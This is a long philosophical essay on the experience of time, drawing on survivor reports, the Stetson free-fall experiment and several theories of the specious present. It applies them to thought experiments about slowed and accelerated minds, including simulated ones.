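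People still make absolute judgements, which Phillips explains by memory. Everyone has learned roughly how much they think, and how much usually happens around them, in a second. The climber can judge from her twenty thoughts that ten seconds passed and the world slowed down, or judge from events in the world that her mind sped up tenfold. Survivors often report both together. Phillips argues that this is hard to explain if they perceive absolute durations, since someone who perceived a slowed world should find her own thinking normal. A defender of absolute durations could say that the world seemed about three times too slow and thinking seemed about three times too fast, but that division would be arbitrary, and matching would still require a three-second experience of a one-second fall.

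The relative account has support besides the climber's case, without which it might look ad hoc. Phillips had already argued for it in his doctoral thesis, *Experience and Time* (2009), by comparing the perception of time with the perception of size. In his example, Alice wakes from a dreamless sleep to find everything around her a quarter of its usual size. In another version, her surroundings are unchanged and she is four times *her* usual size. She can't tell by looking which has happened. If sight presented sizes in metres, it would mislead her in at least one version, and Phillips sees no good basis for saying which. He concludes that people see sizes relative to their own bodies, and he gives the stream of thought a similar role in the perception of time.

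### What survivors report

The best-known accounts come from Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti, who surveyed survivors of sudden danger. Phillips cites their finding that, among those who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent reported that the passage of time had changed, almost always by slowing, and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts. Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, adds that there were 59 people in this group, and that 63 per cent of the 42 people who had not expected to die also reported that time slowed.

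The two percentages for the first group imply that at least 46 per cent of its members reported both changes. Noyes and Kletti also say that people generally described the two changes together. One of their subjects, whose car took a few seconds to stop but seemed to take five minutes, said, "My mind speeded up. Time seemed drawn out."

That is roughly a hundredfold expansion, and the geologist Albert Heim used the same figure in 1892 when he described how mental activity surges in falling climbers. It's hard to believe that anyone's thoughts run a hundred times faster than usual. Arstila takes such numbers as a sign that the experience was too strange for people to estimate its duration properly. Phillips can say something similar, since on his account the number is a judgement that draws on memory, not something the survivor perceived.

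Some experiences of slowed time fit his account less well. Steve Taylor, in Scientific American's *Why Time 'Slows' When You're in Danger*, reports that only about half of the cases he has studied occurred in accidents and emergencies, and others in deep meditation. If people in deep meditation have fewer thoughts than usual, the relative account predicts that events will seem shorter to them. Either something else explains those cases, or the amount of thinking isn't the only standard for how long events seem.

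There is also laboratory evidence, on a much smaller scale. Phillips describes a 1961 study in which Jonas Langer, Seymour Wapner and Heinz Werner moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to judge when five seconds had passed. People moving towards the edge judged that the time was up after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away from it after 4.22. The difference is about 20 per cent, in the direction one would expect if fear makes people think more in each second. But the later experiments in *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* found that anxiety made time seem to pass more quickly and that fear did not change how quickly it seemed to pass.

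### Reading digits in free fall

Another explanation is that frightened people never experience time slowing, and only remember the event as longer than it was. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether perception speeds up by dropping volunteers backwards from a tower into a net. The volunteers fell 31 metres in 2.49 seconds.

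Each volunteer wore a display on the forearm that alternated digits with their negative images. People can read the digits when the alternation is slow, but above a certain rate the two images fuse into a uniform glow. Stetson and colleagues first measured each person's limit on the ground, which averaged 47 milliseconds per cycle by day and 33 at night. They then set each cycle 6 milliseconds shorter than that limit. If people saw the world in slow motion as they fell, the digits should have become readable.

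Seven volunteers used a stopwatch to estimate the length of the fall, first by imagining it after watching someone else drop, and then by recalling their own drop. Their average estimate rose from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds, an increase of 36 per cent. Stetson and colleagues calculated that if vision had sped up by as much, the volunteers would have scored 79 per cent on the digits, but they scored far less, and no better than people who did the same task on the ground. The researchers concluded that time slows in recollection and not in perception, perhaps because frightening events leave richer memories.

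Phillips objects that the test assumes perceived duration depends on how finely the senses resolve events. On his account, only thought has to speed up for the fall to seem longer. If the climber's thoughts ran ten times faster while her eyes worked as usual, she still couldn't read the flickering digits, but the fall would seem to last as long as twenty thoughts normally take.

Arstila also objects that the volunteers knew what was coming, whereas survivors' reports typically concern sudden danger, and that the study doesn't report whether anyone asked the volunteers if time had seemed to slow. He doubts the stopwatch figures too, because people tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they have done it. Compared with the true length of the fall, the first estimates were 13 per cent too short and the later ones 19 per cent too long, so a good part of the 36 per cent difference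 comes from the low first estimates.

How fast time seems to pass can also change without a matching change in how long people estimate an event to be. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, people whose skin conductance rose more, a sign of bodily arousal, felt that time passed more slowly, but the rise did not predict their estimates of duration.

The memory explanation also has trouble with reports of faster thinking. Suppose a two-second fall seems in retrospect to have lasted three seconds, while the number of remembered thoughts stays the same. Arstila points out that people should then remember thinking more *slowly*. Some survivors also seem to have acted on their extra thoughts, which suggests that they didn't invent them in retrospect. A Vietnam War pilot whose nose-wheel strut collapsed at launch said that within about three seconds he had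 recalled over a dozen actions needed to recover the aircraft.

Taylor reports a poll of 280 experiences of this kind, in which 87 per cent of people thought the slowing had really happened at the time and fewer than 3 per cent called it an illusion. This is weaker evidence, since people misled by their memories would also believe that the slowing had happened at the time.

The dispute continues. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, groups Phillips with Arstila as defenders of faster processing in the brain, while *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, repeats the conclusion that Stetson and colleagues drew. The naive view is safe either way. If the climber's fall only seemed long afterwards, she never perceived it as lasting ten seconds, and matching never required a ten-second experience. Phillips would then lose one argument for relative perception but keep the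 argument from Alice.

### When thought and perception slow together

Phillips has considered cases in which everything changes speed together. He borrows Peacocke's example of Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast, and holds that Oscar and his counterpart there, Fast Oscar, would be exactly alike in their awareness of duration. Peacocke had used the example to argue the opposite.

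The thesis also includes a more drastic case, in which someone records an hour of activity in the brain of a woman called Rose and then makes her brain repeat it within a few seconds. Her thoughts speed up along with her perceptions, and Phillips finds it extremely hard to see how she could discover from her own experience that anything was different. She would need a "meta-time" against which to measure both, and he sees no reason to believe in one. He says much the same about slowing down every aspect of a conscious life.

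Phillips is writing about people, so applying his verdict to a computed mind is an inference that assumes the mind is conscious. The arithmetic is the same for both. Let D be the duration of an event and h the time that one thought takes. Apart from comparisons between perceived events, the subject's perception of the event's duration depends on D/h. Uniform slowing by a factor of k multiplies both D and h by k, so the ratio doesn't change. The table assumes an ordinary rate of two thoughts a second.

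| Case | The event lasts | One thought takes | The event lasts as long as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fall | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2 thoughts |
| The climber's fall | 1 s | 0.05 s | 20 thoughts |
| Everything slowed, k = 1000 | 1000 s | 500 s | 2 thoughts |
| Everything sped up, k = 0.000001 | 0.000001 s | 0.0000005 s | 2 thoughts |
| Only thought slowed, tenfold | 1 s | 5 s | 0.2 thoughts |

The climber's fall feels long because her thoughts speed up and the fall doesn't. When a listener is uniformly slowed, the tune she hears slows down along with her thoughts. The three-note tune lasts one and a half thoughts whether it takes 0.75 seconds or twelve and a half minutes, and its notes are still equal in length, so on the relative account it should feel no different. The free-fall test would also come out the same at k = 1000, because the display would slow down as much as the listener's limit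 for reading the digits, which would go from 47 milliseconds to 47 seconds per cycle.

In the table's last case, thought slows while the world keeps its usual pace. Phillips imagines this happening to Rose too. He thinks her thoughts would seem slow relative to the world, but she could not tell which of the two had changed. A computed mind would be in this position if its operators slowed only the part of the program that does the thinking.

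The conclusion about uniform slowing holds even if thought is the wrong standard. Many psychologists explain judgements of duration by an internal clock, in which an accumulator counts the pulses of a pacemaker in the brain. In a uniformly slowed brain the pacemaker slows too, so the accumulator counts as many pulses during the tune as before. Phillips prefers his own account to the clock model, partly because thinking faster would help someone escape a charging tiger, whereas a clock that only made the tiger look slower would give them no more time.

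A program that perceived but never thought would have no inner standard, so it could only compare one perceived event with another. Slowing the program uniformly would preserve those comparisons, but it could never have an experience like the climber's. Phillips might doubt that it was conscious at all, since he thinks non-perceptual mental activity is arguably essential to waking consciousness.

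Others can reject his step from the claim that Rose couldn't tell the difference to the claim that there is no difference in how things feel. The thesis defends a principle behind this step, that someone who has an experience of a certain kind is always in a position to know it. Barry Dainton does not let a subject's judgement settle how long an experience feels, so he could say that the slowed tune feels a thousand times longer and the listener fails to notice. Phillips also credits Lee with the warning that a gradual speed-up, without loss of consciousness, needs more careful thought. The argument from gradual slowing suggests that such cases favour Phillips.

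We can use the relative account to work out how long the slowed tune would feel, but not whether the listener would hear it as a whole. For that, Phillips relies on the idea that the basic units of experience are stretches of time, not instants. When a batsman watches a ball travel the length of the wicket in half a second, he is seeing it move at any given instant, but only because that instant is part of a longer experience of the movement.

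Phillips estimates that these basic stretches last around half a second in humans, and he does not say what would happen to them in a slowed mind. With a fixed window, the batsman at k = 1000 would do too little processing in each stretch to tell one position of the ball from the next. But Phillips ties what people experience to what they can discriminate, and the slowed batsman can still tell the same positions apart, so a scaling window suits his view better.

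### A two-second tone that takes 2000 seconds to compute

Phillips accepts that the naive view implies that anyone who experiences an event as lasting two seconds has an experience that lasts two seconds. This isn't a problem for him, because he denies that anyone experiences events as lasting a number of seconds. Someone who thinks that people *do* perceive absolute durations has to take the implication more seriously. Suppose that a simulated listener, running at k = 1000, hears a simulated tone that seems to her to last two seconds. The computer takes 2000 seconds to simulate the tone and her hearing of it.

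The conclusion depends on what she hears. If the tone is a process in the computer, it lasts 2000 seconds, and presumably her experience of it does too. The tone seems to last two seconds, but the experience lasts a thousand times as long, so the conditional is false. Confining the experience to two of the 2000 seconds wouldn't help, because in any two seconds the computer gets through only two thousandths of a second of the tone.

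A defender of the conditional could instead insist that the tone seems to her to last 2000 seconds and that she calls this length "two seconds", much as residents of Mandik's Slow Earth use "hour" for a hundred of our hours. This keeps the conditional true by adding a difference in feeling that never shows up in anything she thinks or says.

Suppose instead that the tone is an event in a simulated world with its own time. The tone and her experience of it both last two seconds in simulated time and 2000 seconds by the laboratory clock. Their durations match by either clock, and seem to differ only if someone times the tone by one clock and the experience by the other. This defence works only if simulated time is a real kind of duration and not just a number that the program keeps increasing.

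The listener may be hallucinating the tone, as Rose does when her brain repeats its recorded hour. The naive view then uses the tone's apparent duration, which is two seconds. The conditional therefore requires a two-second experience, but the listener has no experience of that length by the wall clock.

Phillips can easily explain all three versions. The tone seems to last as long as four thoughts, and the experience of it does last that long, since the experience and the four thoughts both take 500 seconds.

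A real tone is a harder case. Suppose it lasts two seconds in the laboratory, and the computer records it and then processes the recording over 2000 seconds. If the listener hears the slowed playback, nothing changes. But if she hears the original tone, her experience has not taken on the tone's structure, because the tone lasted only 1/250 as long as one of her thoughts and seems to her to last as long as four. Phillips could treat this as an illusion of relative duration, like the lightning and the heartbeat. Matching would still hold, since it concerns only how long the tone *seems* to last. But the listener would be under the same illusion about every sound that reached her in this way.

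### Whether introspection can measure an experience

The naive view is appealing partly because people seem able to tell how their own experiences unfold in time. Phillips thinks that if someone knocks twice at your door, you can easily say whether your experience of the first knock was longer or shorter than your experience of the second.

Phillips (2008), in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, uses this to argue against the retentional idea that a momentary experience can present a succession. When people reflect on how an experience is laid out in time, they can rely only on how the events seemed to be laid out, so they always judge an experience of succession to be successive itself. Phillips adds that experience can't systematically differ from how it seems on rational reflection, and concludes that experiences of succession really are successive.

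Slowing the mind poses a problem for the argument if it covers absolute durations. In that paper Phillips says that someone with an experience as of a one-second tone will take the experience itself to last a second. The slowed listener would take her hearing of the simulated tone to last two seconds when it lasts 2000 by the wall clock. She would be systematically wrong, by the same factor, about how long each of her experiences lasts. The argument is stronger for order and relative duration. At any k, the slowed listener is right about which of her two experiences of a knock was longer.

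In *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency*, Akiko Frischhut replies to an objection of this kind from Phillips. She argues that it is coherent to hold that an experience of change or duration must differ in length from what it seems to present, and that introspection can't refute this view. If it could, philosophers would have grounds to reject a whole group of theories without any empirical work. She also explores the bolder idea that people have no introspective access at all to how long their experiences last, and suggests that the continuity of consciousness may support it.

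Christoph Hoerl reaches a similar position by a different argument. According to *Comments on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"* (2018), he holds that perceptual experience has no temporal viewpoint. In his view, a description of the successions and durations that people perceive cannot include a separate point in time from which they perceive them. He concludes that people cannot learn anything about the timing of the experience itself through introspection. On this view, someone who says that her experience of the first knock was shorter may be describing the knocks rather than her experience.

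Phillips replies that people understand a question about which of two experiences lasted longer but reject a question about which of two experiences was redder. If introspection revealed only the events, he thinks, we would need to explain why people treat the two questions so differently.

The case of the slowed listener supports Frischhut's bolder idea, but only about clock time. She would learn the same things by introspection at k = 1, so she can't learn by introspection how many seconds her experience takes. The case doesn't help decide whether people have access to the order and relative length of their experiences, because slowing changes neither.

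A philosopher could accept Frischhut's reply, give up matching, and still agree with Phillips that the slowed tune would feel no longer than the original. Phillips's verdict on Fast Oscar requires that people can notice differences in what they experience, but not that they can time the experiencing.

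## The slowed tune on retentional and atomic accounts

Retentionalists reject matching, so on their view the experience of a tune need not last as long as the tune. They need only one brief experience, at about the time the last note ends, that presents the three notes in order. Slowing the mind a thousandfold delays that experience by about twelve minutes, but the listener still has it. So she seems to hear the slowed tune as a whole, whether the window is fixed or scales.

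This verdict is an inference from the theory, since retentionalists have rarely discussed speed. It also holds only if the brief experience survives the slowing intact, which some retentionalists can't take for granted.

### How one brief experience can present three notes

A listener with C, D and E in mind at once must also hear them as successive to hear a tune, because notes heard as simultaneous make a chord. Arstila makes the general point in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time* that the contents of a specious present must seem spread out in time, or they would all seem simultaneous. Retentionalists therefore have to explain how a brief experience can present D as earlier than E.

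C. D. Broad's 1923 theory, in which acts of awareness are momentary, left unclear why the listener doesn't hear D over and over. In 1938 he proposed another momentary theory, which Prosser classes as retentional. In this theory, the contents of an experience differ in their degree of "presentedness", which is greatest for what is happening at that moment and falls to nothing at the far edge of the specious present. Many successive experiences still include D, but each presents it with slightly less presentedness than the last, so the listener hears D recede instead of hearing it repeatedly.

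Edmund Husserl gets the order of the notes by nesting one experience inside another. If R(…) stands for a retention, the listener's state when she hears the third note is

E + R(D + R(C)).

She has a primal impression of E and retains her earlier experience of D, which included a retention of C. Once E has ended, each note moves one bracket deeper in the formula. Her protentions, which the formula leaves out, are directed at a fourth note or at silence. The formula doesn't specify any durations, so a listener whose notes begin 250 seconds apart can reach the same nested state.

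However, Husserl denies that anyone can retain something she has not already experienced, whereas many recent retentionalists allow it, as Phillips points out in *Consciousness time and memory*. The slowed listener meets Husserl's condition, since she heard C more than eight minutes before E began. But suppose operators start a program from a saved copy of its state at the moment E begins. On the recent view, it could immediately hear E as the end of a tune, but on Husserl's view it couldn't, because it never heard the start.

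Michael Tye holds a simple form of the recent view. He says that the experience of A followed by B occurs with the experience of B, "all in one go" (quoted in Chuard 2022, *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents*). Psychologists have made similar proposals. For example, White suggests in *Perception of happening* that the brain builds a simultaneous representation of what it has recently perceived and keeps the different times distinct.

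### Grush's moving estimate

Rick Grush's trajectory estimation model describes how a brain could produce such states. In *On the temporal character of temporal experience, its scale non-invariance*, Grush (2016) supposes that the perceptual system continually estimates what is happening over an interval of about 200 milliseconds, from 100 milliseconds before the present to 100 after it, by combining information about the current situation with expectations about how things usually behave. Someone who opens her eyes to see a bowling ball halfway down a lane can use such expectations to work out where it came from and where it is going.

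Each estimate is a single state that covers the whole interval. It overlaps heavily with the previous one, but the system builds it afresh, using that estimate as a starting point that new information can overturn. A later estimate may therefore differ from an earlier one about the same moment.

Grush thinks that these estimates present events as earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, without marking any of them as happening *now*. He illustrates this with a neuron that fires only when signals from two patches of the retina reach it together. If both pathways are equally fast, the neuron's firing indicates that two flashes were simultaneous. If one pathway is, say, 20 milliseconds slower, the neuron's firing indicates that the flash on that side came 20 milliseconds earlier. This single brief firing carries the information, which stays correct however long it takes to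 reach the rest of the brain. In a brain slowed a thousandfold, the pathway is 20 seconds slower and the flashes are 20 seconds apart, so the neuron still fires.

Grush's model does not by itself cover the three-note tune, because its estimates span only 200 milliseconds, less than one note, and he restricts it to that scale. He thinks experience does divide events into past, present and future at longer scales, and he expects a more standard retentional theory to apply there, though he also allows for an extensional one. At k = 1000, the easy verdict still holds if a retentional theory covers the tune. If an extensional theory covers it, the listener keeps the fine detail within each note, but whether she hears the tune depends once again on the length of the window.

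Dainton objects that models of this kind produce too much experience. If the system makes a new estimate spanning 200 milliseconds every 20 milliseconds, its fifty estimates a second add up to ten seconds of experienced change. Grush replies that this counts the overlaps several times. A machine that resurfaces an ice rink in overlapping loops may do 1,896 square meters of resurfacing, but the rink still has only 1,580 square meters of ice. Similarly, someone who looks at a one-meter board with both eyes doesn't see two meters of wood.

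Slowing the mind gives some support to this reply. At k = 1000, a new estimate arrives every 20 seconds. If we credit each estimate with 200 milliseconds of content, the listener experiences only a hundredth of a second of change per second, and Dainton's surplus becomes a shortage. If we credit each with the 200 seconds it covers in the slowed world, the tenfold surplus returns. Yet she goes through the same estimates as before, so the total seems to depend on how we calculate it and not on how much change she feels.

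### Lee's atoms

Geoffrey Lee argues for a similar view on more general grounds. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), he describes temporal experiences as "temporally unstructured atoms". On his account, an experience of C followed by D presents both notes together, as happening at different times, without containing an experience of C and then an experience of D.

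Lee's main argument concerns what he calls trace integration, which Viera's *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* explains with lightning and thunder. When the lightning strikes, it is too early to experience it as coming before the thunder. By the time the thunder arrives, the brain's first response to the lightning is over, and a past event can affect the brain only through a trace it has left. To report that the thunder came second, or to act or reason on that fact, a person needs a present state that combines the trace with the new sound. Lee assumes that we can normally report, act on and reason about what we experience, so he identifies the experience of succession with this combined state. Since the state represents both events over the same short period, the experience is not divided into an earlier part for the lightning and a later part for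 the thunder.

At k = 1000, the slowed listener begins to hear E more than eight minutes after she began to hear C, and C can affect her then only if her current state contains a trace of it. The trace also fades a thousand times more slowly in a slowed brain, so it is still there when she begins to hear E.

Viera accepts that the brain needs such a state but doubts that the state is the whole experience. When a tone lasts 80 milliseconds, the state that represents its full length grows out of earlier states that represented it as lasting 50, 60 and 70 milliseconds. These earlier states occurred in the right order and at the right intervals, so if they count as parts of the experience, its structure matches the tone's. In a slowed mind the build-up takes 80 seconds, and Lee and Viera would disagree about whether the experience is a brief event at the end or takes up the whole 80 seconds.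 The trace integration argument can't settle this, because it concerns what must be in place when the listener uses the information.

### The same state, twelve and a half minutes later

If Lee is right, the slowed tune ends with an atom that presents three notes in order, as it does at normal speed. Lee comes close to saying this in his work on subjective duration, where he describes one person watching a two-hour film and another watching it sped up to last an hour. He says the second viewer's experience t minutes into the film might be just like the first viewer's at 2t minutes. This is uniform slowing by a factor of two, as long as the viewers' minds differ in speed by the same factor as the films.

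But one of Viera's examples shows why it is hard to say whether the same state still presents the same *lengths*. Susan can't observe two events directly, so she relies on a device with two lights. The colour of one light shows which event came first, and the shade of the other, between yellow and red, shows how long the gap was. If the device and the events both run a thousand times slower, the shade that used to indicate a gap of a quarter of a second now indicates one of 250 seconds.

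Many philosophers think mental states get their content in roughly this way. On Fred Dretske's theory, which Viera uses as his example, a state represents whatever it reliably indicates, given how the system is connected to the world. On this theory, the slowed listener's final state represents a tune lasting twelve and a half minutes. A retentionalist who thought an experience feels as long as the number of seconds it represents would have to conclude that the slowed tune feels a thousand times longer, even though the state itself has not changed.

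One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that how long the tune feels depends on the state itself, not on what the state indicates. The other, which Lee mentions without endorsing, is to say that experience represents how external durations compare with the speed of processes in the brain. That comparison gives the same result at every k, as it does on Phillips's account of the falling climber. So the easy verdict does need an assumption about what experiences represent, though not one about the window. The order of the notes does not change on any of these theories.

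### Whether a stretched atom is still an atom

A strictly momentary experience can't be stretched. If Broad's listener has a different momentary experience at each instant, slowing her spreads the same series over more time, but each experience stays momentary. The easy verdict works best on this version. But Lee's atoms take time, because the brain processes behind them do. He thinks they can still lack shorter experiences as parts, since the stages of the underlying process might be "too short lived to realize any experiences".

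Suppose an atom lasts 100 milliseconds and no 10-millisecond stage of it is long enough to be an experience. At k = 1000, the atom lasts 100 seconds and each of those stages lasts 10 seconds. If the stages failed to be experiences only because they lasted too little clock time, that reason no longer applies. The atom might then have experiences as parts, and so not be an atom.

What those new experiences would be like depends on what happens during an atom. If the brain sustains one pattern that represents the whole tune, each stage might be an experience of the whole tune, and the listener would have the same experience several times over, which seems harmless. But if the brain is still combining traces, the early stages might be experiences of half-finished results, such as three notes not yet in order. She would never mention these experiences, since she says only what she would have said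 at normal speed.

Lee's better option is to read "too short lived" as meaning that too little happens. A 10-second stage of the slowed process contains the same events as the original 10-millisecond stage. If those events weren't enough for an experience before, they still aren't, so the stretched atom remains an atom at any speed. But anyone who adopts this reading can no longer claim to make no assumption about windows. The reading implies that the time an experience needs depends on the amount of processing, which is the scaling assumption applied to the experience itself.

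The alternative is to tie experience to a physical process of a set length, which brings back the fixed-window problem in a different form. Suppose an experience must arise from 30 milliseconds of brain activity, and that the relevant neurons fire a hundred times a second. At normal speed, each neuron fires about three times during one experience. At k = 1000, it fires once every ten seconds, so a 30-millisecond slice will almost always contain no firing from it. Such a slice could contain very little of whatever pattern represented the tune.

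If an extensionalist fixes the window, less and less of the tune fits within it as the mind slows. A retentionalist who fixes the length of the experience can't say that the span shrinks like this, because on her view that length never determined the span. It isn't clear what she should say instead. Perhaps the representation gets vaguer as neurons drop out of the slice, or perhaps experience stops altogether at some speed, but the slowed listener still reports three clear notes.

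### More of the same experience, or a frozen one

If an atom that took 100 milliseconds now takes 100 seconds, it still presents C giving way to D and D giving way to E, and the listener gets through no more thoughts during it than she did at normal speed. She is therefore not stuck on a single chord-like moment of the tune. The waterfall illusion shows that an experience can present movement without its objects seeming to change position, and on Lee's view an experience can also present movement without itself changing.

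In one sense the listener still has more of the same experience, because it lasts longer by the clock. Lee holds that this makes no difference to what the experience is like. Every stage of a steady five-minute experience corresponds to the stage of a fifteen-minute one that comes three times as long after the start, and the two stages feel exactly alike. The same correspondence holds between an atom and a stretched atom. Someone who thinks that experiences come in amounts, with twice as much in two seconds as in one, will not be satisfied by this correspondence, because it leaves amounts out. But even on that view, the listener has more of an experience of a tune, not an experience of a frozen tune.

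The idea of a frozen experience fits better when operators stop the program altogether. If a stored pattern were enough for an experience, the listener would keep hearing the tune as long as the computer kept the pattern in memory. Lee isn't committed to this, because he ties experiences to processes and a stopped program isn't going through one. A retentionalist who believes in strictly momentary experiences needs another reason to deny it.

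### An extended present in a single brain state

Integrated information theory, a recent theory, does specify how much physical time a state needs. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a system has in its current state. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) apply the theory to the specious present and conclude that felt time is "a structure, not a process".

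Their model is a row of seven units, each either on or off. A second row feeds sounds into it as a delay line, so the effect of a tone enters at one end and moves along one unit about every 30 milliseconds. The pattern across the seven units at any moment therefore records the last 210 milliseconds. For instance, if only units D and G are on, two brief tones occurred with silence around them.

A record like this isn't yet an experience of time, because someone would already have to know that position in the row stands for lateness. Comolatti and colleagues try to explain the experience by how the units affect one another. Each unit influences the neighbour on one side much more strongly than the neighbour on the other. A group of neighbouring units therefore has causes shifted towards the "now" end of the row and effects shifted towards the "then" end. There are 127 possible groups, and 79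 of them have causes and effects that don't reduce to those of their parts. Among these 79, the groups of adjacent units correspond to moments, short and long, that overlap and include one another in a definite order. According to the theory, that arrangement *is* the feeling of time flowing away from now.

Like retentionalists, they put the whole present into one brief state. They predict that a longer row of units would support a longer present. Seven units hold less than one note of our tune, but twenty-five would hold all of it. There is little evidence so far, and nobody knows whether the brain contains such rows, though they suggest looking in the auditory areas. They chose the figure of 210 milliseconds for convenience.

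The 30 milliseconds is not arbitrary in the same way, because on this theory a system's states have whatever duration makes its integrated information greatest. Integrated information measures how far the system's causal power exceeds that of its parts. They think that for neurons this duration probably depends on how quickly cells and synapses work. They don't discuss slowed brains, but the calculation can be extended to them. It starts from the probability that the system will go from one state to another over a time τ. If the system is uniformly slowed by a factor of k, the same probabilities hold over kτ. So if integrated information was greatest at 30 milliseconds, at k = 1000 it is greatest at 30 seconds, and the seven-unit present covers three and a half minutes.

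Here the scaling follows from the theory and needn't be assumed. A state of 30 milliseconds would be the wrong unit for the slowed brain, because its neurons hardly affect one another in so short a time. But the derivation requires every relevant physical process to slow down. It doesn't apply to a program slowed by lowering the computer's clock rate, because the transistors still switch as fast as before.

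### When a later event changes an earlier one

The strongest evidence for brief, revisable states comes from postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people experience an earlier one. In apparent motion, a light flashes on a dark screen, and about a tenth of a second later another flashes to its right. People report seeing a single light move across the gap. But the brain has no information about the direction of motion until the second flash arrives, so it is unclear what people experience just before then.

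Grush answers that people first experience a flash followed by a dark screen. When the second flash arrives, the next estimate covers the same interval again and represents a moving light in it, and people forget the earlier version. He argues that extensionalists can't give this answer, because they explain the experience of motion by how experience actually unfolds, and on this account it unfolded as flash, darkness, flash. If they accepted that a false memory of movement was enough to explain the experience of motion, they would have become retentionalists.

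Dainton proposes that experience is delayed. Nothing reaches consciousness until the brain has settled on one version of events, so the person experiences only the moving light. Grush objects that the brain can't predict whether a second flash is coming, so it would have to delay *all* experience by an extra 80 to 100 milliseconds, which is a long time in many sports. If unconscious processes guide a player's fast movements instead, the delay improves only the conscious version of events, which comes too late to help. This last conclusion seems too strong to me, since an accurate conscious version could still help with slower decisions, but the permanent delay does count against Dainton's solution.

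Christoph Hoerl suggests that until the second flash arrives, the experience is neutral between a light that stays put and one that starts to move. But the second flash could appear in any direction, and if it had another colour or shape, the light would seem to change on the way. Grush reckons that the early experience would have to be neutral between hundreds of thousands of possibilities, and he can't see what such an experience would be.

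Phillips tries to do without either a delay or a revision. He discusses the cutaneous rabbit, in which an experimenter delivers fifteen very brief taps, five at the wrist, five 10 centimeters further up the arm and five 10 centimeters above that. When the taps come about 50 milliseconds apart, people feel them hop along the arm at roughly even distances. They feel the second tap above the wrist, but they would have felt it at the wrist, where it landed, if the taps had stopped after the fifth.

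Phillips says that what the person feels just after the second tap, before the sixth has happened, is determined only by the half-second or so of experience to which that instant belongs, as with the batsman watching the ball. The two series of taps produce different longer experiences, so the second tap can feel different in each from the start.

Grush replies with a dilemma. Suppose that a later event settles what I am experiencing now. If my experience can have effects before that event, the future is changing the present, as when Marty McFly's hand starts to fade in *Back to the Future* because his parents may never get together. If it can't have effects until then, it is like the fact that a basket was the game-winning shot, which has no effects until the final buzzer. Grush thinks an experience of motion ought to be able to have effects, such as making the person's eyes follow the light.

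Phillips could accept the comparison with the game-winning shot. On his view, the half-second experience is the cause, and the facts about instants within it are by-products. A person reports that the light moved only after the second flash anyway. But then nothing she does before the second flash can depend on whether she is experiencing motion, which is hard to accept about a conscious experience. *Experience and Time: A Metaphysical Approach* also rejects extended basic experiences because they would make consciousness depend implausibly on the future.

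These intervals stretch when the mind slows. At k = 1000 the two flashes come a hundred seconds apart. If the taps come 60 milliseconds apart at normal speed, the second and sixth are now four minutes apart. The slowed subject still reports a moving light and hopping taps, because she goes through the same processing. On Dainton's view she does not feel the second tap until minutes after it lands, whereas on Grush's view she first feels it at the wrist and a later experience places it further up.

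An experimenter working at normal speed could wait a minute after the first flash and then toss a coin to decide whether to show the second. On Phillips's view, what the subject was experiencing before the toss depends on how the coin lands. This dependence on the future sounds worse when the mind is slowed because it is easier to notice, but slowing the mind doesn't add to it. Even when everything was over in a tenth of a second, a fast computer could have tossed the coin between the flashes.

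The slowed case makes it hard for Phillips to keep his basic units at half a second by the clock. If he did, the sixth tap would fall far outside the unit that contains the second tap, and he could no longer explain why the slowed subject reports that the second tap landed above the wrist. His reply to postdiction works for her only if the units lengthen with k. Grush's account doesn't need any experience to last long enough to contain both taps, but it needs the trace of the second tap to survive until the sixth arrives, as it does in a uniformly slowed mind.

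## A mind run a million times faster

For an accelerated mind, the tune may be over before there is time to experience anything, whereas a slowed mind may lose the tune because the notes are too far apart. At k = 0.000001, all three notes fit into 0.75 microseconds, and an A reaches the listener at 440 million vibrations a second. Mogensen reports that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons, so the figure has some basis, although signal speed also sets limits.

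As with the slowed listener, the verdicts on the accelerated one are inferences, except where a theorist is quoted on other minds.

### Nine days in one present

If the window stays at 0.75 seconds, it covers 750,000 seconds' worth of normal processing, or nearly nine days of mental life. On Dainton's account, a tune the listener heard on Monday and one she heard on Tuesday of the next week would be co-conscious, as directly as two neighbouring notes are for us. Eight hours of dreamless sleep would take her less than three hundredths of a second. Unless gaps block co-consciousness, her last thought at night and her first in the morning would belong to a single experience.

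She would not notice any of this. Suppose she takes Dainton's test and claps three times, a microsecond apart. Asked at the third clap whether she is still directly aware of the first, she says no, as an ordinary person would. If the specious present has a fixed length in clock time, she is wrong, and she would still be wrong if asked after what seems to her like a week.

An extensionalist could avoid this result by treating 0.75 seconds as a maximum. Dainton says that co-consciousness reaches "at most" a second or so, so something else could cut it shorter. If two experiences had to be close together both in clock time and in the amount of processing between them, the accelerated listener would hear her tune as a whole without also hearing last week's. Only a minimum clock length for experiences would be a problem for a mind as fast as hers. The slowed listener would still be unable to hear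 her tune as a whole, because it would last longer than the maximum.

Phillips has more trouble with a fixed length, because he thinks the basic stretches of experience determine what a person experiences at each moment within them. If those stretches stayed at half a second, each would hold almost six days of the accelerated listener's life. Her experience at breakfast on Monday could then depend on what she did on Saturday.

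Retentionalists can't easily accept the fixed window here either. A person can put about 25 steps in order within one specious present, and a nine-day specious present would have to hold 25 million. But acceleration adds nothing to the listener's brain states. Her state when the third note ends contains traces of three notes and perhaps a dim memory of last week, so it cannot present nine days in as much detail as it presents the tune.

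### The shortest human experience

If the window scales with the mind's speed, the specious present shrinks to 0.75 microseconds and the tune fills it. The notes are related to one another as before, so the only new question is whether an experience can be that short.

Laboratory estimates of the briefest human experience range from 25 to 240 milliseconds. Even the lowest estimate is more than 30,000 times as long as the accelerated tune. If no experience could last less than 25 milliseconds, speeding up the tune thirtyfold would put it below the limit; if the minimum were 240 milliseconds, a little over threefold would be enough.

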